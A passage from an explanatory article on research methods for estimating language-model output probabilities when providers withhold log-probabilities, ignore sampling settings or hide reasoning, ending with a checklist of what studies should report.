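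Some services ignore these settings instead of rejecting them. According to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, OpenRouter will ignore temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Sonnet 5. Dai and Fan list Claude Opus 5 as ignoring temperature, but Anthropic's guide describes an error, so the behaviour may depend on how a request reaches the model. For research, an ignored setting is worse than an error because a temperature sweep would appear to run normally, and the researcher might conclude that temperature has no effect on the model. Researchers can check by sending a prompt with many possible answers 50 times at temperature 0 and 50 times at the default. If the answers vary as much at both settings, the service is probably ignoring temperature.

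Google introduced log-probabilities on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) presented them as a way for developers to see why the model chose one word over another. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users reported that the feature had stopped working overnight for Gemini 3 and 3.1. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug and was told that the change was intended and that Gemini 3 models no longer return log-probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google has also told developers that future Gemini models will reject temperature, top-p and top-k.

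The providers have given few reasons for these restrictions. OpenAI's error message says only that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. In the Google forum thread *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a reply to LossFunctionary said that Google had left them out of a newer interface to streamline it. According to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), a third-party guide, Anthropic recommends prompting instead of the sampling settings and points out that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. Log-probabilities can leak facts about a model's design, and this may also have influenced the decisions, though none of these explanations mentions it.

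### Estimating a probability by counting

Without log-probabilities, a researcher can still estimate the probability of an outcome by sampling many responses and counting how often it occurs. If the true probability is p and the n samples are independent, the estimate has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a true probability of 1 percent and 1,000 samples, the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99/1,000) = 0.0031, or about 0.3 percentage points. Roughly 95 percent of estimates will fall between 0.4 and 1.6 percent. The table gives the standard error in percentage points for other cases.

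| True probability | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

For rare outcomes, precision depends on how many times the outcome occurs. Ten expected occurrences give a standard error of about a third of the estimate, and 100 give about a tenth. Comparisons need more samples because both estimates are uncertain. If one prompt produces an outcome 1 percent of the time and another 2 percent, the difference measured with 1,000 samples per prompt has a standard error of 0.54 percentage points, so the true difference of 1 point could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

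Counting sampled responses measures the model together with the provider's decoding settings. In the OpenAI forum thread, one user reported that the API had previously rejected any top-p value other than 0.98 for the affected models. Suppose a provider uses that setting and, at some position, the top token has a probability of 98.5 percent and an alternative has 1 percent. Top-p sampling keeps only the top token, so the alternative will never appear there, however many responses the researcher collects. A count of zero is correct for a study of what users will see, but wrong for a study of the model's own distribution, in which the alternative has a probability of 1 percent.

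Sampling can also partly replace the blocked method of resampling from a chosen token. When ordinary responses start with a given phrase, the text after it has the same distribution as new continuations generated from that phrase. If 20 percent of responses start with "The capital", a set of 1,000 responses includes about 200 usable continuations. This works only for common openings, because the same set would include about one continuation of an opening with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

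Reasoning makes sampling more expensive. Estimating the distribution of the first word should take only one token per sample, but Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons first, and Anthropic warns that a low output limit can leave no room for the visible reply. At $40 per million output tokens, 1,000 samples with 500 tokens of reasoning each would cost about $20, compared with 4 cents for 1,000 single tokens. Researchers also need to finish quickly, because a provider may change the model during a long study.

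### When the reasoning is hidden

Written reasoning settles the answer before the model gives it, so log-probabilities for the visible answer would not show how likely that answer was at the start. The overall probability is an average over everything the model might have reasoned:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) · P(answer | question, reasoning).

If a model's reasoning leads to answer A in 60 percent of runs, the overall probability of A may be only about 60 percent, even though A has a probability of 99 percent after the reasoning in each of those runs. Sampling 100 complete responses would estimate the overall probability to within about 5 points, because each sample includes its own reasoning.

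With open-weight models, a researcher can read the reasoning and find where the runs diverge. This is often impossible with closed models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* states that the API never returns these models' raw reasoning, only a summary or an empty field. A summary can suggest which approach the model took, but the model computed its answer from the full reasoning, so measuring the answer's probability after the summary is not the same as measuring it after the full reasoning.

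Switching reasoning off, where a provider allows it, removes the hidden text but also changes the behaviour under study. A model that gives a wrong answer 70 percent probability without reasoning might almost always answer correctly with it. A researcher who reads log-probabilities with reasoning off should also sample answers with reasoning on and check whether they follow the same pattern.

### Do findings from open models apply to closed ones?

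Researchers often take readings from an open-weight model and hope the results also apply to a closed one. Facts about the decoding procedure do carry over. For example, a temperature below 1 doesn't change which token ranks first in any model.

Findings about the probabilities themselves are less reliable because they often differ between open models. P(True) ranked answers well on Qwen3-4B but did no better than chance on Llama-3.2-3B. When asked for a random number, some post-trained models in Ansari's study gave one number nearly all the probability, while SmolLM2's distribution stayed fairly even. Closed models may differ even more, because they can be much larger and their developers disclose little about their training.

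Models can also behave alike for different reasons. In Dai and Fan's counting test, every model with a clear result, open or closed, lost count beyond some length. But when Dai and Fan changed the internal values that represented the count in six open-weight models, the answer shifted in only three. Since the effect of this change varied among open models, its effect in any one of them is weak evidence about how a closed model works.

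Open models are most useful for making predictions that researchers can test on closed models by sampling. If several open models give one number a much higher probability than the others when asked for a random number, a few hundred requests will show whether a closed model also returns one number unusually often. A prediction that depends on a token with a probability of 1 in a million is impractical to test this way. Older models from the closed model's developer may be closer substitutes where they still return log-probabilities, but a newer model's reasoning training can change the distribution.

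### What a study should report

A model's name doesn't always identify the model that produced the results. Dai and Fan tested a reseller that offered models under Claude, GPT and Grok names. All eight Claude names they tested gave nearly identical answers, including the same mistakes at the same list lengths. Answers under the GPT and Grok names matched those of a single small OpenAI model. The operator later confirmed it was serving one model under the Claude names and another under the rest. A study should therefore report the provider and the dates as well as the model's name.

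| What to report | Details |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, any intermediary and dates of the requests; for open weights, the file version and numerical precision |
| Input | Full prompt, including system prompt and chat template; where the model's reply begins; tokens of any supplied text |
| Decoding | Temperature, truncation, penalties and their order; seed, length limit and stopping rule; whether the service accepted, rejected or ignored each setting |
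| Reasoning | On or off, effort level, and whether the researcher could read the full text |
| Log-probabilities | Values before or after the decoding settings; length of the list; treatment of missing tokens, end tokens and alternative spellings |
| Computation | Software version, type and number of processors, batch size |
| Repetition | Number of samples or repeated readings, and the standard error |

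Researchers should also report default decoding settings, because a provider can change them later. If a provider doesn't disclose its defaults, researchers should state that they are unknown rather than assume a temperature of 1.

Dai and Fan published their exact prompts, settings, code and raw responses, and marked every model that did not allow temperature control. They note that other researchers can repeat the procedure but will not get identical replies. Saved responses, with tokens and log-probabilities where available, let others check the analysis even after a provider changes or withdraws the model.
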